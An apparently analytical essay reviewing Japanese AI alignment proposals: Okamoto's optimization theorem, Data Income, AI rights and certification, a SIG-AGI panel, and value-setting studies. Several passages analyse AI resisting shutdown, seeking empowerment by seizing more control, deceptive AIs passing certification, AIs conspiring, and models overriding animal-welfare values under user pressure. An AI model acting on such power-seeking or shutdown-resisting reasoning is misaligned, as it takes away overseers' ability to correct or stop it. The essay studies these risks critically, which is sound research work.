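Engineers often choose a quantity and design a system to maximise it. Okamoto (2024), in *AI Alignment and Constitution*, argued in March that this is dangerous in AGI and offered a proof called the Optimization Prohibition Theorem. *Is Optimization Correct*, Okamoto's English post about it, extends the warning to targets that everyone approves of, such as well-being, truth or justice. The proof has three assumptions:

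1. Designers give several AIs targets to optimise.
2. The AIs are powerful AGIs with enough resources to reach their targets, and they can use any means.
3. The targets differ, and the AIs can't all reach them together.

Okamoto then considers two of these AGIs. Each has everything it needs, so the other is its only obstacle. Since both will use any means, they come into conflict, damaging each other and violating the rights of people caught in between. Okamoto concludes that designers shouldn't give advanced AGIs such targets.

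Most of this conclusion is already in the assumptions, and what remains doesn't quite follow. Incompatible targets don't always lead to a fight. Suppose two AGIs both want 100 units of computing power, each has an even chance of winning all of it by force, and each would lose the equivalent of 20 units by fighting. Fighting is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each, while an equal split is worth 50. If half is no use to either, they can toss a coin for the whole and still avoid the losses from fighting. The proof therefore needs a further assumption, such as that the AGIs can't trust each other to keep a bargain, which could easily be true but needs an argument.

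The step from conflict to prohibition is also weak, because designers could instead prevent the conflict by limiting the means AGIs may use or by choosing compatible targets. And the theorem doesn't apply to a single AGI with a badly chosen target, which is the danger that instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis most directly suggest.

Okamoto calls the theorem a design guideline and adds that it "does not prohibit all the optimizations", but doesn't say which ones are safe. Okamoto ends the post by inviting comments. On Okamoto's profile on the forum LessWrong, the post has a score of −9 and no comments.

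The March 2024 paper also proposed an alternative called "Relative Value AI" (Kachi Soutai AI) and drafted a constitution for it. This AI would obey the theorem and protect other people's values as well as the rights of AGIs. To find out what that requires, it would consult a "Human Rights Protection AI" that judges questions under Japan's constitution and laws. For example, a Relative Value AI asked to keep a dying patient happy might offer comfort but refuse to hide the diagnosis if the second AI found that the patient had a right to know.

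Used this way, rights limit what the AI may do instead of giving it something to maximise, which is an improvement on an open-ended target. But rights can conflict, as when one person's free expression infringes another's privacy. If the AI resolved such conflicts by maximising the total protection of rights, it would again be pursuing an open-ended target.

### Data Income

The checker and the Human Rights Protection AI would both have to learn norms from examples. There are too few published court decisions to teach them even how to judge similarity in copyright, so Okamoto wants a system called Data Income (DI) to collect more examples.

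Under DI, members of the public would submit data and receive a regular income for whatever passed a screening. Anyone could use the data for free, and a law would protect users from copyright claims. Governments, charities and companies could each run a scheme. They would number every item so that users could search all the schemes together and operators could remove anything that caused trouble. Okamoto compares this to a network of connected national, local and private roads, and wants the state to pay for it as it pays for roads. Okamoto responds to worries about the cost by arguing that failed alignment could do enormous damage and might even threaten humanity's survival.

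Okamoto expects DI to gather far more data than crawling the internet does. This is somewhat plausible, since 100,000 words, about one long novel, from each of Japan's roughly 120 million people would total 12 trillion words. But payment would tempt people to submit AI-written text, so the screening would have to be very good.

In an abstract published by JSAI in August 2024, Okamoto and Yamakawa proposed using DI for "democratic AI alignment". The public would supply data on social norms, AI researchers and companies would make datasets of norms, and qualified voters nationwide would certify the datasets. They also proposed a form of intellectual property to govern how certified datasets are represented, presumably something like a quality mark.

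Suppose this system had existed when Okamoto complained about the smoker, and that of 1,000 people asked about smoking in hospital waiting rooms, 800 found it acceptable and 200 didn't. A company could turn the answers into a dataset by labelling smoking "acceptable", or it could record the split. Voters would then approve or reject the dataset. Okamoto and Yamakawa don't specify a voting rule in their abstract, but under simple majority rule, the dataset that labels smoking "acceptable" could pass easily.

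An AI receptionist trained on the first version would side with the smoker, as Okamoto's parents did. The 200 objectors would be missing from the data, and the child would have been too young to vote. With the second version, the data would at least show that one person in five minded, and the receptionist could seat those people elsewhere. Voters might approve either version, so the minority's treatment would depend mostly on a choice the company made before the vote. Even recording the split might not be enough, since Misaki Inoue notes that recent studies have found language models poor at representing diverse values.

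Votes can also fail to produce an answer. Suppose there are three possible rules, and three equally large groups of voters rank them differently:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ban smoking | Smoking room | Allow smoking |
| B | Smoking room | Allow smoking | Ban smoking |
| C | Allow smoking | Ban smoking | Smoking room |

Two thirds of voters prefer a ban to a smoking room, two thirds prefer a smoking room to allowing smoking everywhere, and two thirds prefer allowing it everywhere to a ban. Every option loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. In *Social Choice for AI Alignment*, Conitzer and colleagues ask how developers should combine conflicting human input like this, a question DI would also need to answer.

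Okamoto partly addresses the problem of outdated majorities by proposing that DI be permanent, because ethics changes, and that each region collect its own data. The objectors to smoking could then win a later vote. The Human Rights Protection AI might protect them sooner if their complaint involved a constitutional right, but Okamoto and Yamakawa don't explain in their abstract when a right should override a certified norm.

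### Which AIs would have rights

In December, Okamoto (2024) returned to AI rights in *Human Rights (AI Rights) and Consciousness of AGI*. The paper has a theorem on why AI rights are necessary, again under certain assumptions, and a new theory of consciousness, Subject Gravity Theory, with proposed experiments to prove it. It also describes a "Fudoshin Architecture" for the well-being of AI, apparently named after the Japanese term for an unshakeable mind. Okamoto reports no experimental results in the abstract.

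That is a serious gap because there is no agreed test for whether an AI has any welfare to protect. Ward, of Imperial College London, examined the related question of whether today's systems have agency, self-awareness and an ability to model other minds, all necessary conditions for personhood, and found the evidence "surprisingly inconclusive". A new theory could settle the matter only if researchers could test it without relying on the AI's reports about itself, since a language model can learn to describe feelings from human writing.

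*Legal Personality and AI Rights of AGI* (Okamoto, March 2025) describes AI rights as both legal rules and features of a machine's architecture. They exist mainly for the AI's benefit, but Okamoto thinks they can also help people live with superintelligence. In *AGI と社会と人類と* ("AGI, society and humankind"), the legal scholar Takehiro Ohya (大屋) of Keio University distinguishes personhood that a being deserves for what it is from personhood that the law grants because the results are good.

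Okamoto relies mainly on the first kind of argument, which, unlike the second, needs the missing test. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), published in the *Virginia Law Review*, makes an argument of the second kind. It starts from the danger that humans and AGIs with conflicting goals will end up in violent competition. But rights granted for human safety lose their justification once they stop making people safer.

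Ohya also asks whether networked AGIs can be counted as individuals. AIs that can copy themselves would raise the same difficulty. To solve this, Okamoto proposed a two-part "AGI Symbiotic Certification" in an abstract that JSAI published in December 2025. The first part would certify that an AI meets social norms collected through DI, and the second that it is kept in a sound state, which Okamoto equates with AI welfare. The certificates would show which AIs hold rights and make it easier to grant those AIs more.

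Inspectors could check some of this without a theory of consciousness, such as whether an AI can stop evaluating, but they couldn't tell whether stopping benefits it. Unlike human rights, AI rights would also depend on passing an inspection to get a certificate. If AIs can suffer, those whose owners treat them worst would be the least likely to qualify, and so would have the least protection.

Okamoto discussed certification further in March 2026, in a 15-minute talk that SIG-AGI lists as "AIエージェント社会とAGI認証" ("AI-agent society and AGI certification"). Certification is harder for a society of agents, because agents that each pass a test alone may still do harm together.

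The December abstract also contains Okamoto's boldest proposal, the "Certified AI Protection System". It would give certified AGIs and superintelligences rights that let them prevent illegal acts by uncertified AIs that people have abused or misused. This could be useful if human police are too slow to stop a rogue AI. But it would also give the most capable systems legal authority to use force against other AIs, based on a test that a deceptive AI might pass. If one of these systems proved dangerous, the authorities would have to withdraw its certificate and shut it down while relying on it for protection. Okamoto doesn't explain in the abstract who could do that, or whether the AI's rights would allow it to object.

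## The case for human-designed goals, and the evidence on control and timing

Yamakawa and Okamoto both plan for AIs that act autonomously. Naoto Iwahashi sees AI as a tool, and argued for that view at a SIG-AGI panel at Hokkaido University in Sapporo on 1 August 2025. The other panellists were Rzepka and Taichiro Endo of Tokyo Gakugei University. Endo had worked in AI for about 30 years but in machine ethics for less than one.

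Yamakawa moderated the hour-long discussion and wrote the report on it from audio recordings. The organisers had titled the panel "The Necessity of Studying Emergent Machine Ethics Now", which presupposed much of what Iwahashi questioned. The version in JSAI's series, *SIG-AGI 30th Panel Discussion* by Yamakawa, Ichise and colleagues (2025), does not list Iwahashi among its six authors. Readers therefore get Iwahashi's case from an opponent, although the SIG-AGI report quotes it at some length.

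### Iwahashi's case

Iwahashi wants AI to extend what people can do, such as an assistant that stops elderly drivers from having accidents. But people whose robot suit does everything for them lose motivation and end up less happy, so users need to still feel that they are the ones acting. Iwahashi also does research in care homes and similar settings, where many people worry that head-mounted displays could harm cognition. Too little data exists on whether the technology makes elderly people happier, so Iwahashi is collecting more.

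Iwahashi thought these questions deserved attention now because AI was unlikely to threaten humanity seriously "for at least the next few decades". Language models had improved more slowly than expected. There were no general-purpose robots, or robots that truly cooperate with people. Researchers had discussed cooperation at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in 2019, but Iwahashi had seen no major progress since.

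Iwahashi also believes that human intelligence developed as far as it did because people have bodies, and that physical limits helped humanity avoid catastrophe. If so, an AI without a body may be less capable, but it also lacks one of the limits that protected people. Iwahashi proposed that humans compensate by giving AI a motive to prevent human catastrophe. Letting AI create its own motives would carry great risks.

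A tool needs no motives, so this proposal must be meant for more advanced systems, and Iwahashi accepted that the dangers could grow as AI advances. But "prevent human catastrophe" is an open-ended goal. An AI could pursue it by forbidding people to take risks. It couldn't pursue the goal while switched off, so it would have the same reason to resist shutdown as Russell's coffee robot, and its resistance would be much easier to justify.

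Yamakawa replied that "such motivations" might arise naturally through instrumental convergence. This could mean that AI will develop motives whatever its designers do, or that it will come to want to avoid catastrophe without being told. Even if he meant the second, instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to avoid catastrophes that would harm its own plans, so it would protect people only as long as it needed them.

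Endo's approach falls between the two. Endo uses theories of adult psychological development to judge the moral stage of a language model, then tries to raise that stage by having the model reflect on dilemmas. One is the Heinz dilemma, in which a man steals an unaffordable drug to save his dying wife. Humans choose the target, a stage that values diversity and wholeness, and the model is supposed to grow towards it. Endo said the models had progressed but hadn't reached the target.

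Psychologists usually score the reasons a person gives in the Heinz dilemma, regardless of the choice the person defends. This is a problem with language models because they have read many such reasons and can produce them without acting on them. Yamakawa also pointed out that if the wife were an AI, someone could pause her and restart her later, so a dilemma that depends on death being final may not suit the beings Endo wants to educate.

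### Where dangerous motives come from

An audience member worried that an AI with no malice towards anyone might use all the sun's energy to explore the truth of the universe. Koichi Takahashi and Yusuke Hayashi had described a theoretical version of this worry at the March 2025 SIG-AGI meeting where Yamakawa presented the Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) gives the full argument.

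They start from a measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which adds up how well an agent does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simpler environments get more weight, so one with a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program.

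AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It considers every such environment and searches through all possible sequences of actions. No real computer could run it. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines a variant called Self-AIXI that replaces much of the search with learning. Self-AIXI keeps a weighted mixture of policies and gives more weight to those that predict its own actions well. It then picks the action that looks best, assuming it will behave afterwards as the mixture predicts.

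Hayashi and Takahashi connect Self-AIXI to empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Empowerment is the largest mutual information that the agent can achieve between its actions A and the outcomes O:

I(A; O) = Σ p(a, o) × log₂ [p(o | a) / p(o)]

Suppose an agent has four actions, each of which reliably produces a different outcome. If it uses them equally often, each outcome has a probability of 1/4 before the action is known and 1 afterwards. The empowerment is log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 bits. If all four actions lead to the same outcome, knowing the action doesn't change the probability, and the empowerment is log₂(1) = 0 bits. It is also 0 if each action produces one of the four outcomes at random, because the outcomes vary but the agent has no control over them.

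An AI scientist that wanted only to learn might have four reliable experiments available, which would give it 2 bits of empowerment. If taking over the laboratory next door gave it 16 distinguishable experiments, it would have 4 bits. After a shutdown, its actions would have no effect, so it would have 0 bits. Under instrumental convergence, an agent seeks power only as a means to other goals. An agent that valued empowerment for its own sake would want the second laboratory and would avoid being switched off, even if neither changed its reward.

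The step from here to Self-AIXI is weaker. Hayashi and Takahashi's version of the agent has an extra term that penalises it for differing from the optimal policy. They show that the term also appears in a formula for "variational" empowerment, an estimate that researchers use when the exact quantity is too hard to compute:

variational empowerment = empowerment − distance from the optimal policy

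As the agent learns, the distance shrinks to zero and variational empowerment rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the ideal agent maximises empowerment. But an agent can learn perfectly without gaining any power. If it is locked in a room where its actions have no effect, its empowerment is 0 bits. Learning still removes the distance, so its variational empowerment rises to its maximum of 0.

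Showing that the agent would leave for a room with more control requires another premise, either that control helps it earn reward, which is the usual instrumental argument, or that its designers gave it a drive for control. *Universal AI Maximizes Variational Empowerment*, a LessWrong post explaining the paper, overstates the case by claiming that agents like AIXI "unavoidably" seek power. Later mathematical work hasn't removed the need for this premise. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that Self-AIXI eventually performs almost optimally under weaker assumptions, but the proof concerns its reward, not whether it seeks control.

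The paper also has no experiments, and it assumes unlimited computing power and an agent that already counts the true environment among its hypotheses. It offers little evidence about how often today's language models will seek power. It is more useful to designers, because an exploration bonus added to help an agent learn could also teach it to collect options. Iwahashi's careful designer would have to limit how an AI pursues a goal as well as choose a harmless one. The result doesn't support Yamakawa's view either, since kind and unkind agents can both use more control, and a shared tendency to seek it is no sign that their values will converge.

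Careful design would also have to work every time. Yamakawa suggested at the panel that the number of AIs with final authority would probably be limited to between 10 and 100, because more AIs mean more chances for one to run out of control or for several to conspire. If each had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure would be about 10% with 10 AIs and 63% with 100. Copies of one model would probably share their faults, which lowers the chance of at least one failure but makes it more likely that many would fail at once.

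Endo asked whether an AI that wanted to survive would build a better AI that might eliminate it. Yamakawa answered that any handover would be gradual, with the new version tested under restrictions first. That describes how a cautious developer, and perhaps a cautious AI, would behave, but it doesn't answer Endo's question. Self-preservation might still slow AIs in developing better AIs.

Experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could offer an agent extra control on the last step of a task, when that control can no longer bring any reward. An agent that still gives something up to get it has a drive for control itself. Researchers could also give equally capable agents different goals and see which ones take access they don't need. If agents did this under almost every goal, and did it more as their abilities grew, Yamakawa's reply to Iwahashi would be right. If designers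 could reliably remove the behaviour, and it stayed away as the agents improved, Iwahashi's proposal would be much more promising.

### How much time there is

At the panel, Endo said that AI had reached the highest human level in mathematics competitions, but that its accuracy as an agent was "not easily improving". Even recent agents from the big companies were unstable in simple operations. Iwahashi agreed that progress was slow. Yamakawa expected researchers to overcome these barriers and called the delay valuable time to prepare.

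Endo's remark was out of date within about a year for simple software tasks. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which ten models had to search a list of activities, check availability and buy tickets. Each model completed between 87% and 100% of its bookings.

Bookings are short tasks, so the result is weak evidence about long projects and no evidence about robots. An agent that can buy tickets still can't do physical repairs such as replacing a broken cooling pump, and Iwahashi's forecast rested partly on the absence of general-purpose machines. The forecast should therefore separate harms that require robots, which could still be decades away, from harms that don't, such as those caused through computer networks or by an AI that gains influence in the way Misaki Inoue described.

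The split also matters to Yamakawa's argument about bargaining power. An AI could become very hard to control as software long before it could repair its own hardware or run a chip factory. During that period, people would have lost much of their control, but the AI would still need them. Yamakawa's proposals would be most useful then, and the period would last as long as robotics lagged behind.

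Endo described how the lag could disappear. Language models are strong in only some areas of intelligence, but if research is one of them, AI systems could invent other mechanisms to cover the rest. Yamakawa called this a "novel form of intelligence explosion". On this view, AI's progress in research is a better early warning than any robot demonstration, because automated research could speed up robotics too.

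Yamakawa could argue for preparation at any speed of progress, since slow progress leaves time to prepare and fast progress makes preparation urgent. But speed affects which preparations can be ready in time. In December 2025, EME still lacked large-scale tests, and Endo's models had not reached their target stage when last described, so both programmes would suffer if AI advanced faster than the panel assumed.

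The best test of Iwahashi's timeline in software is whether agents' success levels off on projects that take a person weeks, especially when the work can't be checked automatically. A useful test in robotics is whether machines can keep a data centre running for a year without people, including repairs to the machines themselves. If they could, humans would lose nearly all the leverage they have from AI's need for their labour.

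### Whether people can set an AI's values and check them

Iwahashi's proposal requires designers to give an AI a value and confirm that the AI has it. Work on attitudes to animals is a useful trial of this, because many people hold inconsistent views about animals and a model can easily learn those views.

In March 2024, Takeshita, Shinto and colleagues, including Rzepka, brought the subject of speciesist bias to SIG-AGI with *Towards Evaluation for Speciesist Bias in AI with Question Answering Datasets*. Speciesist bias means unfairly giving less weight to a being's interests because of its species. They adapted English question-answering datasets to make one in Japanese, and found the bias in some of the Japanese language models they tested. Those models are now old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

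Masashi Takeshita's doctoral thesis, *Implementation of Commonsense Morality in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), supervised by Rzepka, took the question further. Takeshita built a Japanese test of moral understanding with more than 80,000 items. Japanese models did poorly, while OpenAI's GPT-4o did well overall but had trouble with norms specific to Japan. Takeshita also criticizes this approach, because common-sense morality is vague and can be wrong, as its treatment of animals may show. As one alternative, Takeshita trained separate models on utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics, and combined their scores for each action. Designers would still have to decide which theories to include.

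By 2026, researchers were testing what models do as well as what they say. In the travel study, Brazilek and colleagues wrote 13 requests for which the closest match was an activity that exploits animals. For example, a user might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, where the options were a bullfight and five harmless activities. Picking at random would avoid the harmful activities 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did worse, with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 lowest at 19%.

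The scores were low partly because the models were obeying the user, who had more or less asked for the bullfight. When the researchers told the models that their employer cares about "the people, animals, and places" a trip affects, the scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. This is encouraging for Iwahashi because a short description of an employer changed the models' behavior, but it is also a little worrying because a different description could presumably change it back.

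Training might fix a value more firmly. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (April 2026) found that training on about 2,700 synthetic documents made a model more compassionate towards animals, and that the gain survived ordinary fine-tuning. But *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that, in one fairly small model, later training to be helpful weakened such values more than training on code did. Companies train nearly all their assistants to be helpful, so a value that designers put in early might fade before release.

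Checking an AI's goals is no easier than setting them. In *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in 1,088 conversations each. A simulated user first raised an everyday matter involving animals, then asked about welfare directly, then argued back three times. Four models ranked differently on noticing the issue than on holding their position. But an AI judge did most of the scoring, and when three experts scored a sample, they barely agreed with one another. The AI judge's scores were also higher than theirs, by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. If experts can't agree on whether a model has kept its stated view about animal welfare, certifying an AI's motives will be very hard.

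One difficulty is deciding what counts as a mistake. Masaharu Mizumoto, a philosopher at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology who had commented from the audience in Sapporo, addressed this in an abstract that JSAI published in December 2025. Mizumoto defines normativity as the "possibility of error" rather than as a rule, and distinguishes two kinds of error. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man takes margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. If the man takes margarine when his own list has "butter" on it, the mistake is in what he did.

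A model that falsely states that bulls feel no pain makes the detective's kind of mistake. A model that books a bullfight makes the shopper's kind only if it was trying to protect animals. Otherwise it has failed to do what the researchers wanted, but not by any standard of its own. The booking scores can't show whether the model had that aim. Mizumoto thinks the shopper's kind of normativity, which he connects with an AI having a body and a self, will soon be essential for alignment. This is close to Iwahashi's view that embodiment matters, and it suggests that giving an AI a motive may involve more than training it to produce approved answers.

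In March 2026, Roy Siegelmann warned about too much alignment, with the concern being the standard to which models are aligned. According to the abstract in the SIG-AGI programme, Siegelmann also discussed training models to internalise norms of discourse, and ways of comparing systems that depend less on hand-picked measures. The travel study is a small example of models mirroring public opinion. Models avoided an activity more often when its welfare problems got more public attention, with a rank correlation of 0.58 across the 13 scenarios. They refused to book most swims with captive dolphins in Hawaii but almost never avoided the marine park in Orlando.

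Knowing the truth can correct some of this, for instance where people are wrong about which animals feel pain. But it can't determine how much that pain should count against a traditional spectacle, which is Okamoto's point about the neutrality of science. Designers would still have to choose, and someone would need the right to choose for everyone else.

To test fairly whether people can set an AI's values, researchers would write down a value in advance, with examples of what would violate it. They would train it into a model, put the model through normal commercial training, and see how it acts in several languages when users pressure it to violate the value and nothing suggests a test. The human judges would have to agree with each other before scoring anything. If the value lasted, Iwahashi's proposal would be practical at least for present systems. If it didn't, that would be a problem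 for Yamakawa as well as Iwahashi, because EME relies on people to give AI society good starting values.
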